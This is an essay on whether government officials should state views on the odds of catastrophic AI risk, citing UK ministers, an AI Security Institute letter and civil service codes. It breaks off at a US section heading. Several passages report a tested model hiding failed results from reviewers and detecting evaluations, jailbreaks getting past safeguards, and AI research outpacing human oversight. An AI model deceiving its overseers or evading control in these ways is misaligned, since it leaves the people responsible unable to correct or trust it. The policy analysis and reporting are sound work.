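# Should government AI officials stay neutral on catastrophic risk?

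## What it would mean for an AI official to be neutral

In September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for artificial intelligence, said that the logical steps from today's AI risks to human extinction were "quite significant and severe" (Ahmed, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, 2026). When the subject came up again in early December, he suggested that he was worried about extinction (Lynch, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*, 2026).

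The first answer plays the danger down and the second plays it up, but he took a position both times. He could have declined to take one, as plenty of officials do, usually by saying that experts disagree or that the government is looking into it. Should officials decline, and does the public lose something it needed to know when they do so for the sake of balance?

The practice of declining has no settled name, so this report calls it positional neutrality. A positionally neutral official states no view of their own on whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, or how likely that is. They can still fund research, draft bills and argue with company bosses. Positional neutrality also differs from moderation, because an official who says the danger is moderate has stated a view on it. Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*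 (2026) reports that Narayan took a middle position of this kind within days of his September answer, when he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle ground between that and "boomerism".

Officials found the question hard to avoid after Jacob Coxon resigned that September from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew 175 million views within weeks, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the risk above 10 per cent, Ahmed reported. People in the field already knew of these concerns. In 2023 AI experts had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the problem alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026),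 millions of people discovered in one week that researchers routinely put odds on human extinction.

### What the risk is

Catastrophic risk from AI means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or extinction. One possible cause is misuse, where a person or state uses an AI system to do the damage, say by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. Bill Gates had misuse in mind when he said, in remarks that Ahmed quotes, that AI in the wrong hands could drive events that kill a billion people. Another possible cause is loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. This could happen without anyone intending harm.

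In his September answer, Narayan listed cyberattacks, biochemical risk and models that go beyond what humans have asked of them, but he doubted that these would lead to extinction.

The question "could AI kill us all?" is poorly specified, and an official has to choose an event and a date before answering it. Coxon wrote about the end of this decade. In May 2026 an Australian assistant minister, Andrew Leigh, prepared a lecture that cited the philosopher Toby Ord's odds of one in six, according to Michael West Media's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* (2026). Ord's figure is for extinction from any cause over the coming century, so it isn't comparable to Hubinger's 10 per cent.

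Officials have started talking about loss of control this autumn largely because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. A company uses its current model in the research that produces the next one. The next model is better at that research and does more of it, and the company's staff check a smaller share of the work. In late November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), briefed the prime minister on this in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI is a UK government research body that tests advanced AI models.

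According to the letter, as reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), AI led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The directors were concerned that AI systems would take over development and speed it up while people became less able to monitor those systems. They had some evidence on monitoring from AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the model hid failed results from reviewers. The model also suspected it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs, which makes good behaviour in a test much less reassuring.

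*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction a "tipping point". That moment had not arrived when the directors wrote, since AI did not lead three-quarters of Anthropic's research. For its arrival to lead to catastrophe, the systems would also have to pursue something people don't want, people would have to fail to notice or fail to stop them, and the resulting harm would have to be enormous. Two officials can accept every figure in the letter and still disagree about those later steps.

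### Likelihood, acceptability and policy

An official can be neutral about how likely a catastrophe is, about how much risk is acceptable, or about what policy to adopt. People tend to run these together, so it helps to see the sentences side by side:

- On likelihood: "There is about a one in fifty chance that people lose control of AI systems by 2040."
- On acceptability: "One in fifty is too much to pay for what AI offers us."
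- On policy: "Parliament should ban the largest training runs."

An official can estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe without committing to a policy. For example, an official could coherently say, "We put the chance at about one in fifty, and what to do about it is for Parliament." The official would be taking a position on likelihood while staying neutral on policy and on whether the risk is acceptable.

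AISI already takes positions on facts and leaves policy to others, though on smaller matters than the odds of catastrophe. Its staff found that the time they needed to discover a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, and that they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. DIGIT noted that the report with these findings "is not intended to make policy recommendations". In the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan praised the report as "evidence, not speculation".

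An official can also call for action without estimating the risk. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to the prime minister and the heads of the UN and the OECD to demand a treaty on superintelligence. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes the letter, in which Jones took no position on the odds. He wrote that the debate ranged from the end of humanity to "marketing hype", and that "either way" governments had to step in. The 2023 experts' statement likewise set a priority without giving a probability.

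The split between estimating risk and recommending policy is somewhat too neat. An official who announces a one in fifty chance of mass death will push listeners towards regulation, even if the official says policy is up to Parliament. That doesn't seem a good reason to withhold the number, since listeners are responding to what they themselves care about. A more serious difficulty is that how much evidence an official should want before saying "likely" depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger would be worse. Philosophers call this inductive risk. It means that statements of likelihood also involve a value judgement, so an official who claims to be reporting pure fact is overstating a little.

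### Five ways to answer

Suppose a reporter asks an official, "Could AI kill us all in the next ten years?" The reply can take five forms. The sample answers and the numbers in them are invented.

| Form | What the speaker does | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Gives no information about how likely a catastrophe is, by declining or by answering some other question | "We take AI safety very seriously and we are investing in it." |
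| Reporting the spread | Tells the public what range of views experts hold, and in what proportions, without adding a judgement | "Half the researchers in our survey put the chance below 1 per cent, a third put it above 10, and the rest fell in between." |
| Institutional judgement | States likelihood and confidence in the office's name, after an agreed procedure, with no policy recommendation | "The institute judges it very unlikely. Our confidence is low, because the evidence is thin and our own experts differ." |
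| Personal candour | Gives their own view or worry, and presents it as their own | "Speaking only for myself, I think it could, and it frightens me." |
| Advocacy | Presses for a policy | "It could, and that is why we need a treaty this year." |

Officials who avoid saying how likely a catastrophe is usually talk about something else instead. After the September resignation, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told reporters that the UK was a world leader in AI security with the best-funded institute anywhere, as AJ Bell reported. Ireland's Peter Burke said that AI risks must be assessed, according to Burne's *Minister says AI risks will be assessed* (2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to regulatory and technical solutions and to his government's privacy legislation, as CP24 reported in *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026).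 A listener could not tell from any of these statements whether the speaker thought the chance of catastrophe was one in a million or one in three. Solomon also said that such warnings weren't new, which leans towards reassurance without stating it.

Reporting the spread of expert estimates means citing more than one. Leigh's lecture cited one, Ord's, and also ranked rogue AI and engineered pandemics as the most likely ways for humanity to end within a century. According to Michael West Media, he used all of this to argue for stronger guardrails on the industry. The speech combined his own view of the risk with a policy position, as officials' answers often do in practice.

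The closest recent thing to an institutional judgement is a sentence from the AISI directors, which Burnham read to a parliamentary committee (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). "We believe, though remain highly uncertain," they wrote, that AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The directors spoke for their institute and were frank about their uncertainty, but they gave no likelihood, and "could" is compatible with both 2 per cent and 60 per cent.

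Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, spoke candidly about her own view in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), saying that the speed of the technology relative to governments "keeps me up at night". She expressed a worry but gave no probability. Narayan's September answer was also personal candour, since he introduced it as "the candid sense I have". Burnham then moved from the directors' uncertain sentence to advocacy, calling for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries built on four guardrails. Advocates can also argue from the opposite view of the risk. Ahmed reported that Donald Trump called talk of AI risks a hoax and warned that a slower pace would hand China the advantage.

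Officials preserve positional neutrality when they stay silent or report the spread, but not when they give their own view of the odds. Advocacy usually ends it too, though Jones's letter is an exception. Institutional judgement is harder to classify, because the official keeps their private opinion to themselves but the office commits itself on likelihood and the reporter gets an answer. It makes most sense to treat this as the office taking a position.

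### Who is speaking

The same sentence can be proper from one official and improper from another.

An elected minister answers to voters and is supposed to have policies, so advocacy is part of the job. It is harder to say whether ministers, who are seldom experts, should estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe. A career civil servant works for whichever party wins, under a code that requires impartiality. Campaigning for a treaty would breach that code, but it is much less obvious that stating a likelihood would do so.

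A government scientist has a different job. The AI Security Institute describes its purpose as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, so a scientist there who refused to tell the government what the evidence showed would be failing at the job. Telling the public is a further step, and it can embarrass the ministers the scientist works for, since AISI is part of a government department. Outside advisers are freer to speak publicly because governments generally choose them for their judgement and they can resign. A former official such as Jones is freer still, although audiences continue to associate former officials with their old titles.

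One person can also hold two of these roles. When Leung said what kept her awake, she was both an adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and a senior figure at AISI. The Star gave both titles. An adviser can talk that way without much trouble, but the same words from a senior government scientist sound a lot like the institute's opinion.

### Where balance and accuracy conflict

Two citizens might both believe that the chance of catastrophe is one in fifty, but one would accept that risk for the sake of new medicines, while the other would refuse even a risk of one in a thousand. They disagree about values, so an official who serves them both should stay balanced here by not using the office to declare one of them right.

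Now suppose neither of them knows the figure. Balance doesn't help them, because they need someone to tell them what is known and how certain it is. An official can meet this duty of accuracy and the duty of balance by being accurate about facts and balanced about values. The duties conflict only when the official applies balance to the facts and presents "AI could be deadly" and "AI is harmless" as equally supported regardless of the evidence, which is false balance.

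That does not settle the question, because the likelihood of an AI catastrophe can't be measured like the height of a river. There are no past cases to count, so any figure is a judgement, and the people best placed to make it disagree. A defender of positional neutrality can fairly say that an official's number would be one more opinion, presented with government authority. This is the best argument for staying quiet, and it is a strong objection to a minister improvising an estimate on the radio.

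This objection has less force against an office that explains its reasons. Much of the evidence behind the estimate is ordinary fact, such as how often a model detected that it was being tested. How much experts disagree is also a fact. "Experts disagree" is true if half of them say 1 per cent and half say 20, but also if a single researcher in a thousand dissents, and a listener who hears only that phrase can't tell which is the case.

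## What governments have said about catastrophic AI risk

In October 2023, shortly before hosting the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the UK government published its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*. In it, officials wrote that the most advanced models' abilities "may be greater than we have been able to assess" and had appeared faster than they expected. They also wrote that experts disagreed about loss of control, which many thought very unlikely and many others thought a real possibility.

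The officials reported the range of views without giving the proportions, and they added no view of their own. "Many" and "many others" could describe an even split or a very lopsided one.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, did give a view on likelihood in a speech that week. He put complete loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and said it was not something to lose sleep over right now. He also said there was a real debate and that some experts thought it would never happen. "Most unlikely" is a judgment of likelihood, although the speech sounds neutral because it is calm and mentions both sides. His officials had attributed that view to many experts without adopting it. Sunak also argued that the consequences would be serious enough to justify preparing, and he announced the AI Safety Institute, now AISI.

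In Washington that month, the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel that advised the president, warned against letting existential risk draw attention away from the harms AI was already doing. An adviser can give this advice without estimating the odds of catastrophe, although the advice makes more sense the lower those odds are.

At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union then signed a declaration recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories negotiated the text, which gave it something like the agreed procedure that an institutional judgement needs. But they did not include an estimate of how likely the harm was, so a government could sign whether or not it expected disaster.

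By February 2025 ministers were talking differently. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". This was advocacy, although Vance gave no estimate of the risk. People don't usually describe worry about a one in five chance of mass death as hand-wringing, so his audience could infer that he thought the probability was low, and he never had to defend that view.

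Days later the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or free speech. Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, still expressed concern about runaway AI in a 2025 letter to Parliament about the institute. Citing an international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He acknowledged that the government did not yet know the full extent of these risks. The letter also gave no estimate of how likely they were.

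### Dismissal in Washington

In the second week of September 2026, company staff, US lawmakers and the EU were calling for limits on AI. Donald Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). He then called talk of AI risk a hoax.

Calling catastrophic AI risk a "hoax" implies, with great confidence, that its likelihood is close to zero. It also accuses someone of lying, since a hoax requires a person who knows the story is false. An official who uses the word has abandoned positional neutrality as much as one who puts the odds at 50 per cent, and owes the public the same explanation of how he knows. Ahmed reported the remark alongside an argument about losing the lead over China. That may be a good reason to accept a risk, but it doesn't bear on how large the risk is.

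People tend not to see dismissing catastrophic risk as a position, probably because it doesn't require anyone to act. But in this case it had policy consequences. Ahmed wrote that the White House had reportedly warned other G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. A government that thought the danger was real would have found that hard to justify.

Trump had softened by November. *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, 2026). Guardrails would be unnecessary if the risk were a hoax, so his estimate of the danger had presumably gone up.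 But he described only a change in policy, so listeners have to infer the change in his estimate.

Other governments mostly asked for rules too. Constantin reported that the EU wanted global ones. Later in September, a group of heads of state issued a joint statement titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In response, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, made a more specific request in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026), which called for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. In June, the UK and Germany had issued a joint statement about ensuring that people rigorously understand and manage the risks of advanced AI, according to the AI Security Institute's summary. Part of the appeal of such statements is that governments can agree to manage a risk without agreeing on how big it is.

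### Kanishka Narayan changes his tone

The UK's AI minister went through three of the five forms in about ten weeks.

On 23 September Narayan (2026) replied to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade and had written to ask about AI regulation. Narayan agreed that the opportunities and risks of advanced AI "deserve serious scrutiny and informed public debate", and said that the government was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration. At first, though, he did not say how large the government thought the risk was.

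Within a week he was much more forthcoming at the Labour Party conference. When Ahmed asked him about extinction, he said that governments cannot brush aside the fears of people who work in the labs. He added that the risks had only grown and that testing was "clearly insufficient". But in the same answer he called the steps from today's risks to extinction severe.

This is personal candour with some advocacy, since he also wanted the G20 to agree principles. It implies a low likelihood without stating one. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because you can infer little from the number of steps without knowing how probable each one is. Suppose a catastrophe needs five things to go wrong in turn. Its probability is about 3 per cent if each has an even chance given the ones before, but 59 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. One step may also make another more likely. For example,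 an AI system good at hiding its aims from testers would probably be harder to stop as well. Narayan did not say what the steps were or which of them he found improbable, so a listener could not check his reasoning.

In early December, days after Burnham told MPs about AISI's warning, Narayan suggested he was worried about AI leading to human extinction, Lynch reported. This may be a reversal, but worry depends on how bad an outcome is as well as how probable it is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent can think that the steps to it are severe and still be very worried. If Narayan had given even a rough range for the probability in September, the public could have seen in December whether he had changed his mind about the odds or just about how to talk about them.

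### The letter from AISI's directors

AISI had been slow to talk to Parliament. On 7 September Byrne's committee, under its older name, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had left a request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months. "This was not a trivial request," the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote. The date AISI then offered fell in a recess.

De Zoete gave evidence on 13 October, on the last of three panels that afternoon. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving on the first panel. Irving, formerly chief scientist of the AI Security Institute and a contributor to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), appeared as co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta sat on the second panel.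 Byrne said afterwards that MPs had heard "whistleblower warnings about the catastrophic risks that lie ahead", according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

Six weeks later de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's director of research, wrote to Burnham. Their letter runs to four pages, and it reached him on Sunday 29 November. Much of it concerns how far AI companies now rely on AI to build their next models. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German commentary on the letter, summarises the evidence:

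- OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directs, on average, almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every working day of their own. At the start of the year the figure was half a day.
- The agents complete nearly half of these multi-hour research tasks without human help.
- METR, an independent group that tests AI models, estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before because of this.
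- Around 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, far more than people can check.

OpenAI had also placed GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that hid failed results from reviewers in AISI's tests, in its "High" category for AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had placed in that category.

AISI had its own cyber measurements, which track the length of the tasks that a model can finish unaided. Its researchers had found this length doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that by February the doubling time had dropped below five months, which means more than fivefold growth in a year, and that the strongest models released since then are improving faster still.

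The directors concluded from all this that recursive self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times). But they called it "highly uncertain" how far the trend would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no people involved. Burnham read that passage aloud, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces it.

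The directors were blunter about safety techniques. They wrote that current ones have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors were reporting a lack of evidence that the techniques will work, not evidence that they will fail. How alarming this is depends on who should carry the burden of proof. With a new aircraft, for example, most people would want evidence that it is safe before boarding.

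They also explained why they were writing before the evidence was clear. Evidence of a sharp acceleration, or of a company achieving recursive self-improvement, "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted in Self 2026, *Burnham*). They were uncertain when they reached their main conclusion, that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them, and they expected to stay uncertain until it was late to act.

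The conclusions that Burnham read out from the letter by de Zoete and Burnikell fall short of a full institutional judgement because they included neither a likelihood nor an account of how the institute reached its view. Listeners couldn't tell from them whether other senior staff agreed, or whether half of them would have put it more strongly. A letter signed by two people to brief a prime minister doesn't need to include that information, but a public assessment would.

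Another weakness in the evidence is that several of the most striking figures come from the companies themselves, which profit when people believe their models are powerful and may measure "AI-led" work in different ways. AISI can't always check these figures. The Financial Times reported in September, as AJ Bell noted, that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and MPs on Byrne's committee later listed the lack of legal powers to demand access among the gaps in UK rules. But a company that wanted light regulation would have little reason to exaggerate how much of its research runs without people, and it is hard to say which motive is stronger.

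### How Andy Burnham used the letter

Burnham's language had been getting stronger for months. In September, after Hubinger's warning, he acknowledged "risks to national security" in the Commons. Later that month, according to Ahmed, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that AI laboratories were a "multiplier of risk" and offered the UK as an honest broker between competing national interests. Neither remark addressed Hubinger's claim, and national security is a much smaller worry than extinction.

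On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons select committees. Near the start he said he had "something significant to say about AI", according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). When Byrne asked about loss of control and AI systems "advancing faster than our ability to keep them safe", Burnham said he wanted the day to be "the start of a new conversation about AI" and read out two passages from the letter, including the directors' statements of uncertainty. At his request, AISI published the whole letter that afternoon.

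So the MPs heard an unusually honest account of what the government's scientists thought. Most other people heard Burnham's own line, from the Prime Minister's Office press notice, that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The directors thought that capabilities could outrun control but were highly uncertain about it, whereas Burnham said that the world is approaching the point where AI builds itself without human control. The same press notice has a softer version, in which "it looks like we could be approaching" such a moment, but news reports led with the stronger one.

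He then advocated four guardrails for the G20, covering human control, transparency, independent checks and misuse. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He also said it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist. Sunak had said much the same about alarmism three years earlier, when he considered the worst outcome very unlikely.

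The transparency guardrail bears on what officials owe the public. Burnham wants someone to tell governments and the public about the risks, with developers open about what they know. It would be awkward for a government to demand this of companies while keeping its own scientists' assessment private, and Burnham avoided that by publishing the letter. He didn't say what the government itself thinks the risk is.

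Burnham gave a more committed answer that afternoon about an attack a few days earlier on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the UK benefits system. Before the investigation had finished, he told the MPs that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Shortly afterwards he said that the government was "confirming" that it was an AI-enabled attack. Although he went from inference to certainty within one answer, the public learned what he believed and why.

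Linking the attack to the tipping point was less helpful. The Prime Minister's Office cited the attack to show why the work on keeping people safe matters. But using AI to break into a government system is misuse, and the letter's main concern was loss of control. The attack is good evidence that AI makes attackers faster, but it provides almost no evidence about whether future systems will escape oversight. A listener could easily conclude from the link that loss of control had already begun.

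### How the letter went down

Press reactions were mostly alarmed. In Denmark, *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026) described an ominous letter from a country whose AI policy had been looser than the rest of Europe's, and said it had caused surprise around the world. The senders' identity added to the alarm. ai-monitor stressed that AISI is a state testing body, not a group of activists, and praised its directors for a sober assessment without doomsday rhetoric.

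Byrne was supportive and claimed some credit, pointing out that many of the principles Burnham announced were in a report his committee had published a fortnight before. That report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), is more definite than the letter. The MPs wrote that the most capable models "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". Eleven days later the government's specialists said only that something similar could happen. The MPs' claim is broader, since managing risks includes having adequate rules on reporting incidents as well as keeping control of AI systems. Still, it is odd that a committee of MPs sounded surer about the state of the technology than the scientists who test it.

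A sceptic could fairly complain that "could" is nearly impossible to prove wrong. If capabilities stay under control for the next ten years, the directors will not have been mistaken, because they only said that control could be lost. Giving a likelihood by a certain date would have exposed them to being wrong, and for that reason would have been more useful to Burnham.

### The statements side by side

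The table sorts the main statements. "Likelihood" and "confidence" refer to the speaker's own view unless the entry says otherwise.

| Statement | Form | Likelihood | Confidence | Weight of expert opinion | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government paper, Oct 2023 | Reporting the spread | Experts' views only | No | Both sides, no proportions | No |
| Sunak, Oct 2023 | Personal candour | "Most unlikely" | No | "Some" think never | Yes |
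| US advisory committee, Oct 2023 | Advocacy | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bletchley signatories, Nov 2023 | Advocacy | No ("potential") | No | No | Yes |
| Vance, Feb 2025 | Advocacy | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kyle, 2025 | Nearest to institutional judgement | No ("possibility") | Yes, extent unknown | One expert report | No |
| Trump, Sept 2026 | Personal candour | Near zero, implied | High, implied | No | Yes |
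| Narayan, letter, Sept 2026 | Silence | No | No | No | No |
| Narayan, conference, Sept 2026 | Personal candour | Low, implied | No | Lab staff "very worried" | Yes |
| Trump, Nov 2026 | Advocacy | No | No | No | Yes |
| de Zoete and Burnikell, Nov 2026 | Nearest to institutional judgement | No ("could") | Yes, low | No | No |
| Burnham, Nov 2026 | Advocacy | No ("approaching") | AISI's, read aloud | No | Yes |
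| Narayan, Dec 2026 | Personal candour | No ("worried") | No | No | No |

Eight of the thirteen statements advocate a policy, and none contains a number. Several speakers cited expert worry or disagreement, but no one told the public even roughly what share of experts think a catastrophe is likely.

Three speakers in the likelihood column gave or implied a view of the odds, and all three indicated that they were low: Sunak, Trump in September and Narayan at his party conference. The speakers who seemed more worried used words such as "could", "possibility" and "approaching", which don't commit them to any particular odds. Andrew Leigh's one in six is only a partial exception, because the figure is Ord's and covers extinction from any cause.

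A citizen who collected every official estimate of the odds of catastrophe would find only reassuring ones. This may be because people who think a catastrophe is unlikely feel more certain, while people who are worried are often worried because they don't know. A less innocent explanation is that saying "unlikely" carries little political risk for an official, while saying "fairly likely" invites the question of why the government hasn't done more. Thirteen statements can't show which explanation is right.

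## What the rules of public office require

The rules of public office mostly don't forbid officials to give the public odds of an AI catastrophe. The main codes in Britain, the US and the EU require officials to be neutral between political parties, and they often keep civil servants out of public arguments about policy. They also require accuracy on matters of fact, and none of them requires neutrality about how likely something is. But the British rules in particular let ministers decide whether the public hears from an official at all.

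### Civil servants in Britain

British civil servants work under *The Civil Service code* (UK government, 2015), which is part of their employment contract and lists four values: integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality.

Impartiality is the requirement that sounds most like positional neutrality. It means acting "solely according to the merits of the case" and serving governments of different political persuasions equally well. A scientist is impartial if she tells a Conservative minister that loss of control is fairly likely and later tells a Labour minister the same thing on the same evidence. She would breach the code if she changed her estimate to suit the party in power.

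Under objectivity and honesty, she must "accurately present the options and facts", must not "ignore inconvenient facts" when advising, and must not knowingly mislead ministers, Parliament or anyone else. The duty to present facts accurately covers "information and advice, including advice to ministers", so it extends beyond private memos. Suppose an official has a survey in which nine in ten researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 5 per cent, but tells a newspaper only that experts disagree. Her statement is true but hard to defend under the code, because it leaves out an inconvenient fact, the proportion who gave that estimate.

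The code allows an official to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event if she can show how she reached the estimate and doesn't present it as a measurement. The objection that the accuracy clauses don't apply to such a probability, because it isn't a fact, is partly right. But civil servants often advise ministers on things that haven't happened yet, such as the size of the prison population in ten years, and they are still expected to be careful.

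The restriction on speaking comes under integrity. Civil servants need "Ministerial authorisation for any contact with the media", a requirement the government added in 2015. The Institute for Government, a think tank, says changes of this kind don't need a vote in Parliament. Civil servants also must not disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. So an official must be accurate whenever she speaks, but a minister decides whether she speaks to reporters. If she is told to keep quiet and does, she hasn't misled anyone, so she can follow all the rules even if the public learns nothing.

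If a minister orders a civil servant to mislead people, she can complain to her managers, then to an official the department has appointed to hear such complaints, and then to the Civil Service Commission. If she still can't carry out the order, she has to resign. None of these steps involves telling the public, although whistleblowing law may protect her in some circumstances if she does.

Ministers tightened their control over officials' public speaking in 2025. Tevye Markson reported in *New rules on officials speaking in public will have 'chilling effect'* (2025) that internal guidance had barred mid-ranking and senior officials from speaking at events with question-and-answer sessions, or where they expected the media to attend. Georgia Gould, then a Cabinet Office minister, defended the approach by citing an older rule, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025). The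 rule requires officials to get clearance in advance for any publication, broadcast or public discussion that draws on their official experience.

The government had softened its position by October. Markson reported in *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public* (2025) that scientific and medical experts could continue to speak to the public and the media, as could officials with operational independence. AISI's scientists presumably count as experts. But Nick Thomas-Symonds, the minister responsible, still wanted ministers to be "the primary voice for the government". In March 2026 he told Parliament that updated guidance was still in development, according to Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2026). The Institute for Government, which acknowledged an interest because it wants officials to speak at events, argued that senior officials should be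 able to speak frankly in public about what has gone wrong.

Other rules apply when an MP asks the question. The Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), often called the Osmotherly rules, tells civil servants that they appear "not in a personal capacity, but as representatives of their Ministers". They should keep to fact and explanation as far as possible and not offer personal views on government policy. They should also be as forthcoming as they can, and withhold nothing that a member of the public could get through a freedom of information request.

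Suppose an MP had asked Henry de Zoete in October for the chance that people lose control of AI by 2040. He could have answered, because the ban on personal views covers government policy and this isn't a policy question. But he would have been answering on a minister's behalf, and the minister would have had to account to Parliament for the number. The rules also allow an official to say that a question is one for the minister, but that response is meant for policy questions, and using it to avoid a question about likelihood would stretch it.

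MPs don't have to accept such an answer. In *The accountability of civil servants*, the House of Lords Constitution Committee pointed out that the Osmotherly rules are guidance from the executive and do not restrict select committees. MPs can also call former officials such as Geoffrey Irving, who no longer speak for any minister.

### Ministers and candour

Ministers, unlike civil servants, need not be impartial between parties, and their duties of openness are stronger. Under the UK's *Ministerial Code* (2025), which Keir Starmer issued as prime minister, they should be "as open as possible with Parliament and the public" and refuse information only when disclosure would not be in the public interest. They must also give due weight to impartial advice from civil servants. A minister who thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely can't claim that a duty of balance prevents him from saying so.

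Under collective responsibility, ministers argue in private and then keep "a united front" once they have reached a decision. They must not reveal each other's individual views or the advice civil servants gave. But the rule applies to decisions, and a probability isn't a decision, so Kanishka Narayan is free to have his own estimate of the odds of catastrophe unless the cabinet has agreed a line on them. The prime minister is the final judge of whether a minister has broken the Ministerial Code, so in practice a minister's freedom to speak depends a lot on what the prime minister will tolerate.

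The UK Parliament may soon make it riskier for ministers and officials to mislead people. The *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* is popularly called the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster, which killed 97 people and which the police lied about. Civil Service World's *Duty of candour* (2026) reported that MPs backed it in July 2026, and Parliament's website still listed it as a bill in late November. The version that left the Commons would require public authorities to adopt codes that expect their staff to act with candour in matters relating to their work.

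The bill would also create an offence of misleading the public, with up to two years in prison. A prosecutor would have to prove several things:

- The official meant to mislead the public or was reckless about it.
- The official knew, or ought to have known, that the conduct was seriously improper.
- The dishonesty was significant or repeated, and concerned something of significant concern to the public.
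- It caused harm or could have done so.
- It fell well short of the proper conduct of the job, and a reasonable person would think it seriously improper.

An official who declined to give odds would almost certainly be within the rules, since declining isn't dishonest. An official who read an internal assessment putting the chance of loss of control at one in five, then told the public there was nothing to worry about, might break them, because the drafters count "concealment" and "obfuscation" as forms of dishonesty. So might an official who knowingly exaggerated the danger, if the exaggeration could do harm.

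### Advisers from outside government

In 2009 the British home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt as chair of the government's advisory council on drugs. Nutt had argued in public that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs, including cannabis, and Johnson thought he had crossed into campaigning against government policy. But the relative harm of drugs is a factual matter, though a listener could easily conclude from Nutt's claim that the cannabis laws were wrong. A government AI scientist who gave high odds of catastrophe while ministers were trying to attract AI companies might well be dismissed too.

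The government drew up new rules in response, according to the British Ecological Society's *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*. Under these rules, the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government*, advisers may tell the public what they advised, "including when it appears to be inconsistent with government policy", subject to normal confidentiality. They can also talk to the media independently of the government. In return, they should "respect the democratic mandate of the government" (copy published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023), which means they may contradict ministers about the evidence but have to accept that ministers make the decisions.

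The UK government's *Scientific advice to government* (2010) applies these principles to people who provide independent advice. AISI's staff are government employees, so it isn't clear that they qualify. A professor who sits on an advisory committee a few days a year can warn the press about something the minister would rather keep quiet, while AISI's director of research, who has seen far more of the evidence, has to ask for permission. There seems to be little reason to give the less informed person more freedom to speak to the public.

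### The United States

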